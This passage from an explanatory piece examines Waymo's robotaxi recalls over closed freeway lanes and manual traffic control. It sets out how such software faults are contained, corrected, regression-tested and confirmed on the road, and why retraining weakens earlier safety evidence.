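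The recall documents that Rivers describes list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. One group of three taxis entered a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, after these incidents and the one with the police traffic break. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

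Waymo replied that the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended freeway driving in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway trips. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its corrective actions work. Potter reports that this includes showing that its cars respond reliably to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter also reports that the DMV has set no timetable.

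The incidents often came in groups, as one would expect of taxis with the same software. They involved five taxis on one day in April, seven on one day in May, and three on each of two days in November. A requirement like this one, invented as an example, could limit the size of such groups: "Within one minute of a taxi entering a closed lane, the operator must direct all other taxis away from that stretch of road." In a group of seven, it could protect workers from the last six taxis but not from the first.

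### An officer who disappears from view

The other November recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a taxi had followed an officer's directions at an intersection, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo completed the software update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

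The taxi probably treated the instruction as valid only while it could see the officer. Testing the requirement with an officer in plain view would not have revealed this. The missing rule could be that an instruction to stop remains in force until the officer withdraws it or a remote assistant confirms that it no longer applies. The Tempe and Cruise crashes also involved a system that lost information about a person it had detected earlier. Engineers should therefore look for the same weakness in other functions, such as the response to a pedestrian who disappears behind a van.

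### From a fault to a confirmed fix

A sound update has five steps:

1. **Contain the fault.** The operator restricts the service before it has a remedy, for example by closing freeways to its taxis. It can also return to an earlier software version if that version lacks the fault.
2. **Correct the requirement.** Engineers establish whether it was missing, wrong, unmet or poorly tested, and change it if necessary.
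3. **Retrain or reprogram.** Developers add examples or change a rule, and record the data, settings and software version.
4. **Retest for regressions.** A regression is a new failure in something that used to work.
5. **Confirm the fix in the field.** The operator releases it to a few vehicles first and compares the results with a target set in advance.

Waymo contained its freeway problem with restrictions in April and May but acted more slowly in November. If it had closed the freeways to its taxis after the incidents of 5 and 6 November, the three incidents on 9 November would presumably not have happened. Returning to the software used before the 20 August release might have stopped the school bus violations weeks earlier, though it would also have removed that release's improvements. California's new rules allow local emergency officials to impose one form of containment themselves,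 by declaring a zone that driverless vehicles must leave and may not enter.

Regression tests should compare the two versions scenario by scenario. Suppose the old software fails 60 of 10,000 recorded or simulated scenarios and the new software fails 40. The new version may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 15 others, which the totals alone would not show. Engineers need to examine all 15, because even one could be serious, for example if it involves a school bus.

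Confirming a fix on the road takes longer than installing it. Suppose taxis wrongly passed one in 500 stopped school buses before a fix, and the operator wants to show with 95% confidence that the rate is now below one in 5,000. The operator needs 15,000 encounters without a violation, which takes 30 school days if the fleet encounters 500 stopped buses each school day. If the operator installed the fix at the start of the summer holidays, it would collect almost no evidence until autumn.

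Requirements for closed lanes are even harder to check, because 20 taxis passing the same cones provide little more evidence than one. The incidents behind Waymo's second recall began on 1 October, more than three months after it resumed freeway service on 25 June. The operator should therefore count separate closures, with different layouts and lighting, instead of weeks without an incident.

### Why a fix reopens settled evidence

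In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions use a changed piece of code. Retraining can change a learned component's response to any input, and the effects can spread to components that developers left alone. The feature that cleared the way for buses had caused no known violations of this kind until the predictions it relied on changed. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the hazard analysis, at least for security threats, whenever a safety-related component changes. After a developer retrains the prediction model, the rest of the safety case might need the following treatment:

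| Evidence | Still valid? |
|---|---|
| Proof of the following distance | Yes, if the assumptions about braking and response time still hold |
| Tests of the pedestrian detector | Yes, if it shares no trained parts with the prediction model |
| Scenario tests of the whole car | No, because the planner now acts on different forecasts |
| Expected number of calls to remote assistants | Only after a new estimate, because the taxis may hesitate in different places |
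| Crash rate over past miles | Only for the earlier versions |

A modular design keeps more of this evidence valid than an end-to-end model does, since retraining a single network affects perception and planning together.

Each software release weakens the crash record as evidence of safety. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every 11 weeks, each version accumulates 44 million miles, about a sixth of the distance needed to draw any conclusion about deaths. The operator then has to argue, mostly from regression tests, that each version is at least as safe as the one before. Such an argument would have been wrong about school buses in August 2025.
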